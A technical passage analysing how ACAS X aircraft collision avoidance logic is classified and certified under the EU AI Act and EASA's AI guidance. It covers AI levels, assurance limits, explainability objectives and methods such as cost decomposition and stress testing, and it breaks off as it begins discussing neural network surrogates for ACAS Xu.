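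The Commission's guidelines do not resolve this. They exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or speed up or approximate traditional optimisation methods, on the grounds that these do not go beyond basic data processing. But they also list search and optimisation methods among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that can make a system AI. The exclusion seems aimed at tools that make a calculation faster, such as a learned model that accelerates a physics simulation. ACAS X fits it poorly because it produces an instruction to a pilot.

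In practice, EASA's own scope matters more, because the Act applies to aviation only through aviation rules. EASA limits Issue 2 to systems that contain at least one machine-learning model, trained by supervised or unsupervised learning and frozen at the time of approval. A table computed by dynamic programming is not such a model, so ACAS X falls outside Issue 2. The proposed Issue 3 could cover a future variant through its chapters on reinforcement learning or symbolic AI. A manufacturer of ACAS Xa equipment that follows the accepted standards can reasonably proceed without the AI guidance, but a manufacturer that computes a new table for a new type of aircraft should ask EASA for a written position.

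A neural network trained to reproduce the table is within scope as a frozen, supervised model. An applicant would have a weak argument for relying on the Commission's exclusion because the network approximates the result of an optimisation. The network's output determines what the pilot hears, and no conventional optimisation follows it. Issue 2 also contains two objectives for surrogate models, which approximate a more complex reference model, so EASA has foreseen learned approximations of this kind.

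| Test | TCAS II rules | ACAS X table | Neural network trained on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted | Not AI | Arguable | AI |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Not AI on the better reading | Support both readings | AI on the better reading |
| Issue 2 | Outside scope | Outside scope | Within scope |
| Proposed Issue 3 | Outside scope | Unclear for new variants | Within scope |

A unit that uses a neural network and one that uses a stored table could issue the same advisory in every tested encounter, yet only the first would have to meet the AI objectives. This difference is defensible because the objectives concern the evidence behind the advisories, and a learned model needs different evidence than a stored table does.

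### How EASA assigns an AI level

EASA has the applicant first list the end users, the high-level tasks they perform with the system, and what the system includes. A concept of operations then describes who does what in each scenario, including those in which the system performs badly. The applicant chooses a level and justifies it only after these steps.

The levels build on a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions. In the encounter at 8,000 feet, interrogating transponders is *information acquisition*, and estimating the time to closest approach is *information analysis*. Selecting "Climb" over "Descend" is *decision-making*, and pulling up is *action implementation*. EASA combines these functions with the authority that the end user keeps:

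| AI level | The system's part | End user's authority | Collision avoidance design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports acquisition or analysis of information | Full | Camera-based traffic detection |
| 1B | Supports decision-making | Full | RA flown by the pilot, on one reading |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | RA flown by the autopilot |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | None of the four designs |
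| 3A | Decides and acts automatically; the user can override after an alert | Limited | Uncrewed aircraft with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts automatically without supervision | None | Uncrewed aircraft with no supervisor |

A system has one level, which does not change in flight. If several levels apply, it takes the highest. A unit that issues both TAs and RAs therefore takes its level from the RAs, even though a TA alone only adds to what the pilot knows. EASA assigns levels only to systems with machine-learning models, so ACAS Xu with its standard table has no AI level under Issue 2, however much it does by itself. The four designs below all include a learned component.

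### Three designs with a fairly clear level

*Camera-based traffic detection.* EASA's example of level 1A is an enhanced visual system on the flight deck that detects and indicates traffic. It extends what the pilot can see, and the pilot decides what to do. If the system also recommended a manoeuvre, it would be level 1B.

Such a product may be the first of its kind to gain approval. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. This forecast, from a brief background note, does not establish that the system was certified. An applicant citing it as a precedent should first confirm its status with EASA.

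mefby also describes a new level 0 in Proposed Issue 3, for systems that analyse information with no direct user and no link to a decision. A learned tracker inside a collision avoidance unit might look like a candidate, since the pilot never deals with it. But its tracks feed the choice of RA, so it has a link to a decision. Under Issue 2 it would share the level of the whole system.

If the autopilot flies the RA, the design fits level 2A because the crew monitors the autopilot and can disconnect it. At this level, EASA requires that the user be able to monitor and override every automatic decision or action. EASA's comparable example is an automatic landing that the pilot can break off to go around.

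Level 2B would require the crew and the system to share an understanding of the situation and reassign tasks in real time. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot. Collision avoidance has a fixed division of work, and 25 seconds is too little time to negotiate a different one.

Level 2A is a sounder choice than 1B because EASA tells applicants to classify at the level of the user's whole task and not to divide the system into lower-level functions. The task here is to avoid the other aircraft, and the crew experiences the decision and the manoeuvre as one automatic response. An applicant could argue for 1B by treating the autopilot as a separate, conventional system, since EASA excludes tasks that belong to systems without machine learning. The learned component would then only compute an advisory, but this argument relies on the kind of division EASA tells applicants to avoid.

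An uncrewed aircraft that responds alone is at level 3A if a remote supervisor intervenes only after an alert, and at level 3B if nobody has that role. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one aircraft's flight when the system raises an alert. An uncrewed aircraft may still be at level 2 if a remote pilot watches that one aircraft continuously and can override each manoeuvre. Issue 2 contains no objectives for level 3, so a level 3 design depends on Proposed Issue 3.

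### The pilot who acts but must obey

EASA's scheme has no category for a system that makes a decision for a person to carry out. An RA flown by hand comes close to that description, so the applicant has to choose between Levels 1B and 2A.

Several points favour 1B. EASA separates level 1 from level 2 by how decisions are carried out, and here the pilot moves the controls. A level 1B system may show the user only some of the possible options, so a system can qualify without listing them all. The pilot may also decline an RA in the narrow cases that operating rules allow. The FAA states that ACAS "does not alter nor diminish the responsibility or authority" of the crew.

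The case against 1B is that level 1 systems, as EASA defines them, cannot make decisions. A collision avoidance unit compares the options, selects one and announces it as an instruction. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The rules give the pilot no general right to withhold approval, so the system seems to have authority over the choice of manoeuvre.

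If legal duties set the level, that objection would put an airliner with two pilots at the controls at the same level as a remotely supervised drone. At 3A, the user can override the system only where safety requires it, and the exceptions to following an RA are of much the same kind. EASA describes the user's authority in terms of capability, and a pilot who is flying the aircraft is clearly capable of intervening. The pilot is less capable of cross-checking the decision, which EASA also expects at 2A, because nobody can verify a projected closest approach in the five seconds allowed for a response.

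Level 1B is therefore the better reading of the text, but there is real doubt about it. EASA says that applicants should assume the higher level when in doubt, so the applicant should assume Level 2A unless EASA agrees to 1B.

Choosing the more cautious classification, Level 2A, adds fairly few requirements. Operational explainability applies at both levels, and EASA anticipates no change to the European certification rules for either. Level 2A also calls for giving the user feedback on what the system has decided or done, which the spoken and displayed resolution advisory (RA) already partly provides.

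### What assurance level the function needs

The assurance level comes from the safety assessment, which classifies failures by their effects. In airworthiness practice, a catastrophic failure condition generally leads to level A, a hazardous one to B, a major one to C and a minor one to D. The AI level does not indicate how dangerous a failure would be, and EASA points out that even a level 1A application could be safety-critical.

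A collision avoidance system can fail by not issuing a needed RA or by issuing a wrong one. A missing RA removes a layer of protection but does not put two aircraft on a collision course. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it. They put the current rate for jet transports at about one collision in 650 million flight hours. If losing the system made collisions eight times as frequent, the rate would be about one in 80 million flight hours. This figure is rough because many encounters involve two equipped aircraft.

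A wrong RA is worse because it can cause a collision between aircraft that would have missed each other. Safety assessments can often take credit for a crew noticing and correcting an error, but they can take little credit here because the crew's duty to follow the RA removes much of that protection.

These effects suggest a hazardous failure condition and level B, which is also the level usually associated with TCAS II software. The level for a particular installation has to come from its approval documents, so an applicant should confirm it there and in the aircraft's safety assessment before planning any work on a learned component. The FAA refers applicants to another circular, AC 20-151, for approval of the system on an aircraft. It also lists the technical standard order (TSO) that sets minimum equipment standards for each version: TSO-C119c for TCAS II version 7.1, TSO-C119d or TSO-C119e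 for that version with hybrid surveillance, and TSO-C219a for ACAS Xa.

### EASA's limit on learned components

EASA will initially accept supervised learning only where the *AI/ML constituent* contains no item at level A or B. A constituent is a group of hardware and software items that includes at least one learned model and the conventional processing before and after it. For unsupervised learning, EASA will accept only level D. EASA says it set these restrictions because experience with the guidance is limited and applicants do not yet have means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

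If the RA function needs level B, a neural network cannot replace the advisory table under this policy, even if it is trained to imitate the table. A computed table can operate at that level because it counts as conventional. The limit also affects conventional software inside the constituent, so a designer would have reason to keep level B functions, such as coordination with the other aircraft, outside it.

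There are four ways an applicant might try to work within the limit, and they are not equally promising.

- *Reducing the level through architecture.* Designers can ordinarily assign a lower level to an item if an independent item would contain its failure. EASA rules out such reductions for items within an AI/ML constituent. An applicant who wants credit for a conventional monitor outside the constituent should settle the point with EASA before fixing the design.
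- *Adding a backup.* EASA suggests monitoring the learned component's output and switching to a traditional system if it goes wrong. For collision avoidance, the existing table could serve as that backup. But EASA accepts this kind of mitigation only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, and it cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment.
- *Claiming a net safety benefit.* The reduction in Proposed Issue 3 would bring a level B function just inside the limit, but it conflicts with the ban on reductions in Issue 2.
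- *Keeping the learned component away from RAs.* A camera could trigger TAs and leave RAs to conventional logic.

The last option has a close precedent. The FAA describes an optional function of ACAS Xa for aircraft that broadcast their position but have no working transponder. These aircraft can trigger a TA but never an RA, because the system issues RAs only for aircraft it has actively interrogated. The function therefore limits a less certain source of information to the alert that requires no manoeuvre. A learned detector could enter service on the same terms, probably at a lower assurance level, although that case would be weaker if crews came to rely on the detector and looked outside less.

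### Which explainability objectives apply

Issue 2 has 19 explainability objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19. The first nine concern engineers, certifiers, maintainers and investigators, and the other ten concern end users. In Chapter D, EASA adjusts the objectives by AI level and assurance level. Depending on the assurance level, an objective is either optional for the applicant or required, with or without independent checking.

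The table below shows the effect of the AI level. The entries for end users follow the expectations in EASA's human factors chapter. Those for the other groups start from EASA's position that any safety-related AI system should be explainable. Once the safety assessment has set the assurance level, the applicant should look up each objective in Chapter D, because a lower assurance level can make some objectives optional.

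| Objectives | Camera-based detection (1A) | RA flown by pilot (1B or 2A) | RA flown by autopilot (2A) | Uncrewed aircraft alone (3A or 3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03: identify who needs technical explanations and choose the methods | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Outside Issue 2 |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07: indicate confidence; monitor inputs, outputs and confidence | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Outside Issue 2 |
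| EXP-08 and EXP-09: record the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Outside Issue 2 |
| EXP-10 to EXP-17: give the end user clear, relevant, timely and valid explanations | Existing flight-deck rules, such as CS 25.1302, suffice | Relevant | Relevant, with feedback on the automatic action | 3A: enough to support an override; 3B: none |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19: train users for monitoring outputs and warn of unsafe conditions | Advisable, since crews need to know when the camera is unreliable | Relevant | Relevant | Outside Issue 2 |

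The level 3 entries reflect what EASA anticipated in Issue 2, so an applicant should check them against Proposed Issue 3. A manufacturer that sells one unit for both manual and automatic response should use the autopilot column for every installation, even on aircraft whose crews always fly the RA themselves, because the AI level reflects the most that the system can do.

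## Explaining the decision logic to engineers and certifiers

When ACAS X advises a pilot to climb rather than descend, an engineer can explain the choice exactly by showing how much lower the expected cost of climbing was. That difference depends on the weights that designers gave to collisions and alerts, and on a model of how pilots and aircraft behave. A technical explanation has to include both the weights and the model, because otherwise it will satisfy only people who already accept them.

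The ACAS X table falls outside the scope of Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper but is still worth assessing against objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03. The reasons for the table's advisories also underlie those of a neural network trained on it, so an applicant must be able to explain the table to explain the network fully.

### Who has to understand the logic, and for what

Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than end users who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities, expected expertise and any assumptions about training. Under EXP-02, the applicant should identify what each of them needs. At a minimum, EASA expects the explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect residual bias in the model, and help show that it has no unintended behaviours.

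These goals carry over to ACAS X with one adjustment. A learned model usually picks up bias from its training data, whereas a computed table picks it up from the model of encounters that its designers wrote. An applicant could complete the two objectives like this:

| Who | Expertise to assume | Question to answer | EASA's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer of the logic | Probability, optimisation, flight operations | Which cost or assumption produced this advisory? | Input-output link; residual bias |
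| Equipment manufacturer's engineer | Airborne software, little optimisation | Does the unit look up and combine the costs correctly? | Input-output link |
| Certification specialist | Safety assessment, development assurance | Where could an advisory make a collision more likely? | Unintended behaviour |
| Safety investigator | Flight operations, recorded data | What did the other options cost at that second? | Input-output link |

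The manufacturer's engineer needs the least explanation. Nearly all the complexity is in the table, which the manufacturer receives ready-made. Katz and colleagues note that the industry standards also supply the surrounding logic as code in the programming language Julia. An engineer can therefore build a correct unit without knowing why any advisory is the best one.

EASA treats confidence in a model's performance as a precondition for explaining it. An applicant should therefore have the performance evidence before working much on explanations, since a clear explanation of an unreliable model is of little use to a certifier.

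### How the designers compute the table

MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method for the FAA. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version in enough detail to follow step by step. Later versions use the same method with different costs and models.

The designers first reduce an encounter to five variables, which together make up its *state*:

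- *h*, the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own;
- *ḣ₀*, one's own vertical speed;
- *ḣ₁*, the other aircraft's vertical speed;
- *τ*, the seconds left until the horizontal distance is smallest;
- *s_RA*, the advisory in force and the time left until the pilot responds to it.

A table needs a finite number of entries, so the designers place a grid over these variables. The early version has a grid line for every 100 feet of relative altitude up to 1,000 feet above or below, every 250 feet per minute of vertical speed up to 2,500 climbing or descending, and every second up to 40. With 23 possible values for the advisory, this gives about 8.7 million states.

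Next, the designers model how one state leads to another. They assume that until a pilot responds to an advisory, each aircraft's vertical acceleration varies at random from second to second, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. They also assume that the pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds at a quarter of g, and to a changed advisory after three seconds at a third of g. For each state and advisory, the computer tries five combinations of random accelerations, calculates where the aircraft would be a second later, and divides the probability among the nearest grid points. Engineers write the result as T(s, a, s′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

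The designers then put a cost on each event they want to avoid:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The negative cost is a small reward that favors ending an alert once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos concede that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", though they deliberately gave an alert a low cost compared with an NMAC.

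If the ratio between those two costs is 0.01, an alert is worth issuing when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point, leaving aside any later alerts. *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, a related conference paper by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, sets the alert cost at 0.001, which lowers that threshold to a tenth of a percentage point. Neither figure is mathematically preferable, so an applicant should take the costs from the design data for the version in question and treat published values as illustrations.

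Finally, the computer works backwards in time by dynamic programming. At the closest point of approach, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they are not. One second earlier, the computer works out the cost of each action from the costs it has just found, and it repeats this second by second:

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · Jₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

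Jₖ(s) = the lowest Jₖ(s, a) over all available actions a

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, such as 0.01 for a first alert. The sum is the average cost of what may follow, weighted by probability. *k* is the number of seconds left. The table stores Jₖ(s, a) for every state and action.

Each cost in the table is calculated on the assumption that the system will select the lowest-cost action at every later second. The cost of "no alert" is therefore the cost of waiting one second and then acting as well as possible, which is usually much lower than the cost of never alerting.

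According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), an encounter has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe. The backward calculation accounts for all of them in about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

### How the system uses the table in flight

Engineers call the probability distribution that the tracking software forms each second a *belief*, and write b(s) for the probability of state *s*. The system averages the stored costs over the belief and selects the action with the lowest average:

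selected action = the a that minimises Σ b(s) · J(s, a)

A simpler design that looked up only the most likely state would ignore the danger even if the aircraft were only slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe. Averaging over the possible states avoids this error, but it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next second, so it gives an action no credit for reducing uncertainty. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that the technique tends to do badly on problems where actions that reduce uncertainty matter.

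The time to closest approach is uncertain too, because either aircraft may turn. A second stored table gives the probability that the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in one second, two seconds and so on, and the system also averages the vertical costs over those times. An engineer needs both tables to reproduce an advisory. According to Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, splitting the problem in two reduces the storage needed from more than a terabyte to about 500 megabytes.

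The system also adds some penalties in flight. Katz and colleagues give the example of a penalty on descending at low altitude. When the other aircraft has sent a "do not climb" message, the system enforces it by adding a large penalty to every climbing advisory. With several aircraft nearby, the system finds each action's worst result across all of them and selects the action whose worst result is least bad. An explanation built from the stored table alone will be wrong whenever one of these additions changed the outcome, so designers should list them separately in any record of the decision.

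### One decision in numbers

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos publish the costs behind one simulated advisory. Another aircraft approaches head-on while climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute. At 15 seconds into the encounter, "Descend" has a cost of 0.012, no advisory 0.013 and "Climb" 0.020. The system issues "Descend" and later strengthens it, and the aircraft pass 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II first advises a climb, then reverses it, and the aircraft pass 94 feet apart.

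"Descend" has the lowest of the three totals, but a designer can't tell why from the totals alone. The alert penalty accounts for 0.010 of the 0.012, so "Descend" must carry very little collision risk. The 0.013 for no advisory could be mostly collision risk or mostly the penalty for alerts expected a second or two later, and a designer would draw different conclusions in each case. The margin of 0.001 is only a tenth of the alert penalty, so a slightly higher penalty would probably have delayed the advisory.

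An invented example can show the split. Suppose an airliner is flying level, 20 seconds from the closest point of approach, with another aircraft 200 feet below it. The tracking software assigns an 80 per cent probability to the other aircraft being level and 20 per cent to it climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, which would put it about 130 feet above the airliner's present altitude by then. The NMAC probabilities below are also invented, but the event costs come from the 2011 report. The example leaves out the small reward for not alerting.

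| | Climb | Descend | No alert yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability if the other aircraft is level | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| NMAC probability if it is climbing | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| **Collision risk**, weighted 80 to 20 | 0.020 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| **Cost of alerting now** | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| **Expected cost of later alerts and reversals** | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| **Total expected cost** | **0.032** | **0.113** | **0.062** |

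The system issues "Climb". Descending would carry about the same alert penalty but raise the collision risk by 0.078, because the airliner would probably have to pass through the other aircraft's altitude. Waiting would lower the alert penalty by 0.006 but raise the collision risk by 0.036.

The split also helps an investigator see what could have changed the advisory. More than half the collision risk of "Climb" (0.012 of 0.020) comes from the less likely case, in which the other aircraft is already climbing. If the probability of that case rose from 20 per cent to more than about 71 per cent, "Descend" would become the best-scoring option. An investigator who finds that the crew heard "Descend" in this situation would therefore check the tracking data and any coordination message before the table.

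### Reasons that lie outside the table

If the designers in the same example had set the cost of a first alert at 0.1, and the probabilities were unchanged, the cost would be 0.122 for "Climb" and 0.116 for waiting, so the crew would hear nothing for at least another second. A full recalculation would also change the later advisories and therefore the probabilities. But because the two aircraft are in the same positions, the difference would still come entirely from the designers' judgement of how much an unnecessary alert matters.

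Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested tables with alert costs of 0.01 and 0.1 on simulated encounters based on nine months of radar data. They had optimised these tables against the worst of three assumptions about how erratically aircraft manoeuvre. The higher alert cost reduced the share of encounters with an alert from 96 to 83 per cent, but it raised the probability of an NMAC about tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.0029. TCAS II was less safe than either table, with an NMAC probability of 0.0113. The encounters were deliberately dangerous, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary flights, but a certifier could reasonably ask who approved such a trade-off and on what grounds.

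The aircraft model can produce stranger results. In the early version, the system issues no first alert when five seconds or less remain, even if a collision is imminent. The model assumes that pilots always take five seconds to respond, so an alert that late would add a penalty of 0.01 without preventing the collision. A real pilot might respond sooner. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model behind the actual ACAS X logic allows for a wide range of response times, which removes the fault. An engineer who checked only the penalties would conclude that the system was right to withhold the alert, because the error was in the assumed response time.

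The table can also delay an alert when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, even though this looks like the most dangerous case. Waiting shows whether the other aircraft will end up above or below, which avoids an advisory that would soon have to be reversed. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay. Another odd case is an aircraft already climbing fast towards traffic just above it. "Climb" can then be the best advisory, because there is too little time to stop the climb and pass below.

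All three cases make sense once somebody explains the model, but a certifier cannot tell from a surprising advisory alone whether the reason is sound. Parallel runway approaches show how a gap in the model can cause a real problem. In tests reported in 2012, ACAS X issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS in these approaches, although it issued 40 per cent fewer overall. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace the increase to the designers' decision to leave parallel approaches out of the model. This is the closest thing in a computed table to the residual bias that EASA wants applicants to detect. Inspecting the table would not have revealed the problem, since every entry was optimal for the encounters the designers had modelled.

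The explanation should therefore include the settings. In Flight Safety Foundation (2014), Michael Castle, an engineer under contract to the FAA, compares changing the behaviour of ACAS X to turning three knobs on a radio. Designers can adjust how the system treats uncertainty about the present state, its model of how encounters develop, and the costs. For each, an applicant should record the value, the reason for it, and the tests that led to any change. Katz and colleagues describe alternating between such changes and new simulations for 15 months, so the record for a mature design will be long, and it will contain reasons that no later analysis of the table could recover.

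### Seeing the policy as a whole

Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document the methods that will meet these needs, and state whether each method explains the whole model (a global explanation) or a single output (a local explanation). Designers call the complete set of advisories, one for each state, the *policy*.

The designers of ACAS X rely heavily on plots of the policy. A typical plot has time to closest approach on one axis and relative altitude on the other, with a colour for each advisory. The designers used these plots to discover that the system delays alerts when aircraft are at similar altitudes and issues none in the last five seconds before closest approach. A certifier can read such a plot with little training and compare it with what a pilot would expect.

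However, each plot shows only two of the five variables and fixes the other three. Covering the early version completely would take 21 × 21 × 23 plots, or more than 10,000. People look at a few dozen, usually simple cases in which one or both aircraft are level, so they can miss errors elsewhere. The plots also assume that the state is known exactly and leave out the costs added in flight. They are good evidence that the policy is sensible in the cases they cover, but weak evidence that it has no unintended behaviours.

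A more useful plot for certifiers colours each state by the probability that an NMAC will follow if the pilot complies with the policy. Engineers can calculate this for all 8.7 million states in eight seconds, using a recursion much like the one that built the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimate that random simulation would take 17 years, even at one minute per state. A computer can then search the results for states in which issuing an advisory is riskier than issuing none, so people need to review only those. Engineers can also test the designers' assumptions by running the calculation with a different aircraft model from the one that produced the table.

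*Decision trees* describe the policy in words. A program fits a tree of yes-or-no questions to the policy, such as "is the other aircraft more than 200 feet above?" and "do fewer than 20 seconds remain?", and each branch ends in an advisory. A short tree resembles the hand-written rules of TCAS II, so it appeals to engineers who know that system. But the boundary between "Climb" and "Descend" depends on several variables at once, and a tree that tests one variable at a time needs many small steps to follow a slanting boundary.

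A high rate of agreement can therefore be misleading. A tree that matched the table in 99 per cent of states would still be wrong in about 87,000 of them. Its errors would tend to cluster along the boundaries, where the choice of advisory is most delicate. The tree is useful for teaching and for exploring the policy, but it should not serve as evidence of what the system will do unless the applicant replaces the table with the tree and validates it as a new design.

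### Accounting for a single advisory

For one advisory, the best method available is *cost decomposition*, the split used in the invented example. It needs no approximation. Once the policy is fixed, engineers can run the recursion separately for each kind of cost:

Jₖⁱ(s, a) = Cⁱ(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · Jₖ₋₁ⁱ(s′, a*)

Here *i* is one kind of cost, such as NMACs or reversals, and *a\** is the action that the full policy selects in state *s′*. The parts add up exactly to the stored total. The early table is 263 megabytes, so five such tables would need about 1.3 gigabytes. They can stay on the ground because the aircraft needs only the totals.

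Decomposition would give the investigator the breakdown missing from the published example, where only the totals are known. It cannot justify the costs or the aircraft model. Because it also gives averages, a collision risk of 0.02 might come from many mild possibilities or one severe one. Listing the result for each possible state in the belief, as the invented example does, partly solves this problem.

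*Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the output. For ACAS X, it might attribute most of a "Climb" advisory to the relative altitude and some to the aircraft's own vertical speed. The scores depend on a comparison case that somebody has to choose, and they represent inputs poorly when those inputs matter only in combination. When an aircraft is already climbing towards traffic above it, the altitude difference favours "Climb" only because of the vertical speed and the short time remaining, and three separate scores would hide that dependence. Because ACAS X has five inputs and a fast table, changing one input, looking up the costs again and reporting the result is simpler and more accurate.

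Most of the methods that EASA lists under EXP-03 come from an earlier project with the company Daedalean on neural networks that interpret camera images. EASA calls the list illustrative for that reason. Some of the ideas still apply to collision avoidance:

| Method for image networks | What it does | Use for an advisory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter visualisation | Displays the patterns that parts of the network respond to | None for a table |
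| Maximally activating inputs | Finds the image that triggers the strongest response | Find the state in which one advisory beats the others by most |
| Generative methods | Create artificial images to probe the network | Create encounters that trigger a chosen advisory |
| Local approximation | Fits a simple model around one output | Describe nearby states; unreliable close to a boundary |
| Activation visualisation | Displays the network's internal response to one image | None for a table |
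| Saliency maps | Mark the pixels that influenced an output most | Measure sensitivity to each of the five inputs |

An applicant who copied EASA's list into a certification plan would therefore commit to two methods that do not apply to a table and omit cost decomposition, the most informative method. EXP-03 lets the applicant choose the methods, and EASA expects research to produce better ones. A plan that explains why a listed method does not fit should be easier to defend than one that includes it as a formality.

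### Looking for failures: proofs and stress tests

Certifiers want to know whether the system could ever give dangerous advice. Plots and decompositions help only with situations someone thought to examine, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation that meets its stated assumptions. In one common approach, engineers describe the encounter as a *hybrid system*, in which aircraft move continuously and advisories change at separate moments. They then prove for which starting positions an advisory keeps the aircraft apart.

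The earlier estimate for an encounter at 8,000 feet provides a simplified example. A pilot who responds to "Climb" after five seconds gains about 460 feet in 25 seconds. If the other aircraft stays level, "Climb" is safe whenever that aircraft starts no more than 360 feet above, because the two will then be at least 100 feet apart. This condition is itself an explanation that a certifier can check by hand. If the table gives "Climb" for a level aircraft 400 feet above, the two would pass about 60 feet apart, and the engineers would have a counterexample.

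Researchers found counterexamples when they compared a development version of the ACAS X table with regions proved to be safe. A counterexample needs investigation, but it is not always a fault. The table may rely on strengthening the advisory a few seconds later, in which case the fair test is whether any later advisory could still restore a safe distance. The table may also allow a small risk in an unlikely state to reduce alerts in likely ones. The designer then has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, and the certifier can use the counterexample to ask about a specific case.

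A proof holds only under its assumptions, so the 360-foot condition no longer guarantees anything if the pilot responds after eight seconds or the other aircraft starts to climb. Engineers can prove a condition that allows for slower pilots and manoeuvring traffic, but the safe region shrinks as they allow for more, until hardly any advisory is provably safe.

In *adaptive stress testing*, a search program controls everything uncertain in a simulation, such as sensor errors, the pilot's delay and the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable combination that ends in an NMAC. This helps when failures are too rare for ordinary simulation. If an NMAC had a probability of one in a billion, engineers would need to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability reliably. Katz and colleagues count collision avoidance among the first uses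 of the technique, which others have since applied to flight management systems and self-driving cars.

A successful search for failures can leave engineers with hundreds of them and no idea what they have in common. Lee and colleagues group the failures with *grammar-based decision trees*. Each branch of the tree tests a statement about how the encounter developed, rather than a single number, and the statements are built from a small vocabulary that the engineers define. In an invented but representative example, one group might consist of encounters in which "the other aircraft levels off within five seconds of the advisory, and the pilot has not yet responded". A certifier can read this description, ask how often the situation occurs in real traffic, and check whether a design change removed the failures.

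This method comes closer than any other to EASA's goal on unintended behaviours, because it starts from actual failures and produces statements that people can discuss. However, a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, and the groups describe when the system fails but not why it chose its advisory. Engineers can look for the reason by taking one encounter from each group and breaking down its costs second by second. This would show whether the system underestimated the risk, or estimated it correctly but calculated that the cost of alerting outweighed it.

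No single method serves all four groups in the first table above. For a design like ACAS X, a reasonable minimum under EXP-03 would be cost decomposition for designers and investigators, calculated risk over all states for certifiers, and stress testing with grouped failures for designers and certifiers. The manufacturer's engineer mainly needs test encounters with known costs at each step. Proofs are worth the extra effort if the applicant wants to claim that a particular kind of advisory is always safe. If a neural network replaces the lookup table, it needs further checks, because these methods explain the network only to the extent that it matches the table.

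### Policies learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, which EASA added in Proposed Issue 3, can produce an avoidance policy from simulated encounters without a grid or a table. This removes the limit on the number of variables, so a designer could include wind, terrain or several other aircraft directly. Katz and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that such techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning to make the resulting logic safe.

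How much an engineer can explain depends on what the program learns. Some methods learn an estimated cost for every action, so an engineer can compare actions as in the ACAS X table, where "Climb" cost 0.032 and "Descend" cost 0.113. But the learned costs are not guaranteed to be consistent with one another. An engineer can test this with the recursion given earlier. The estimated cost of an action should equal its immediate cost plus the average estimated cost of the states that follow. If the two sides differ by more than the difference between two advisories' costs, the learned costs do not explain why the program chose one advisory over the other.

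Other methods learn only which action to take, or how probable each action should be. They give engineers no costs to compare, so engineers have to estimate them by simulating each alternative many times from the same starting point. This can work well for an investigation, but it shows what would have happened in the simulator, not why the network chose its action. That choice may have depended on some accidental feature of the training encounters.

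Cost decomposition is possible for a learned policy if the designer plans for it. The program can learn separate cost estimates for collision risk, alerts and reversals, and add them up to select an action. Adding the decomposition after training is harder because engineers must then estimate the separate costs of a finished policy and show that these estimates match its behaviour. An applicant planning to use reinforcement learning should therefore settle the explanation needs under EXP-02 before training.

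Plots, attribution and stress testing work on learned policies without much change, since they need only inputs and outputs, but engineers lose complete coverage. They could calculate the risk from all 8.7 million states of the early ACAS X table because somebody had listed those states and the probabilities of moving between them. A policy with continuous inputs has no such list, and its simulator may contain the probabilities only implicitly. Engineers can sample as many states as they like, but to make any claim about the states between samples, they need either a proof or a convincing argument that the policy changes smoothly there. That argument is hardest to make near the boundaries between advisories, where a small change in the inputs can turn "Climb" into "Descend".

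## Checking a neural network that replaces the advisory table

A neural network can approximate the ACAS Xu advisory table in roughly a thousandth of the memory, but engineers lose the stored costs that explain each advisory, because the network consists of several hundred thousand weights with no individual meaning. Researchers have tried to compensate by proving properties of the network, checking that its data cover the right conditions, and keeping part of the table on board as a fallback. The strongest guarantees so far apply to simplified research systems. They can establish that a network gives the same advisory as the table, but the network may not preserve the table's reasons for that advisory.

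### Why ACAS Xu needs a smaller table

ACAS Xu also advises turns, and its table for these depends on seven variables, two more than the early vertical table, and every added variable multiplies the number of entries:

- *ρ*, the distance to the other aircraft;
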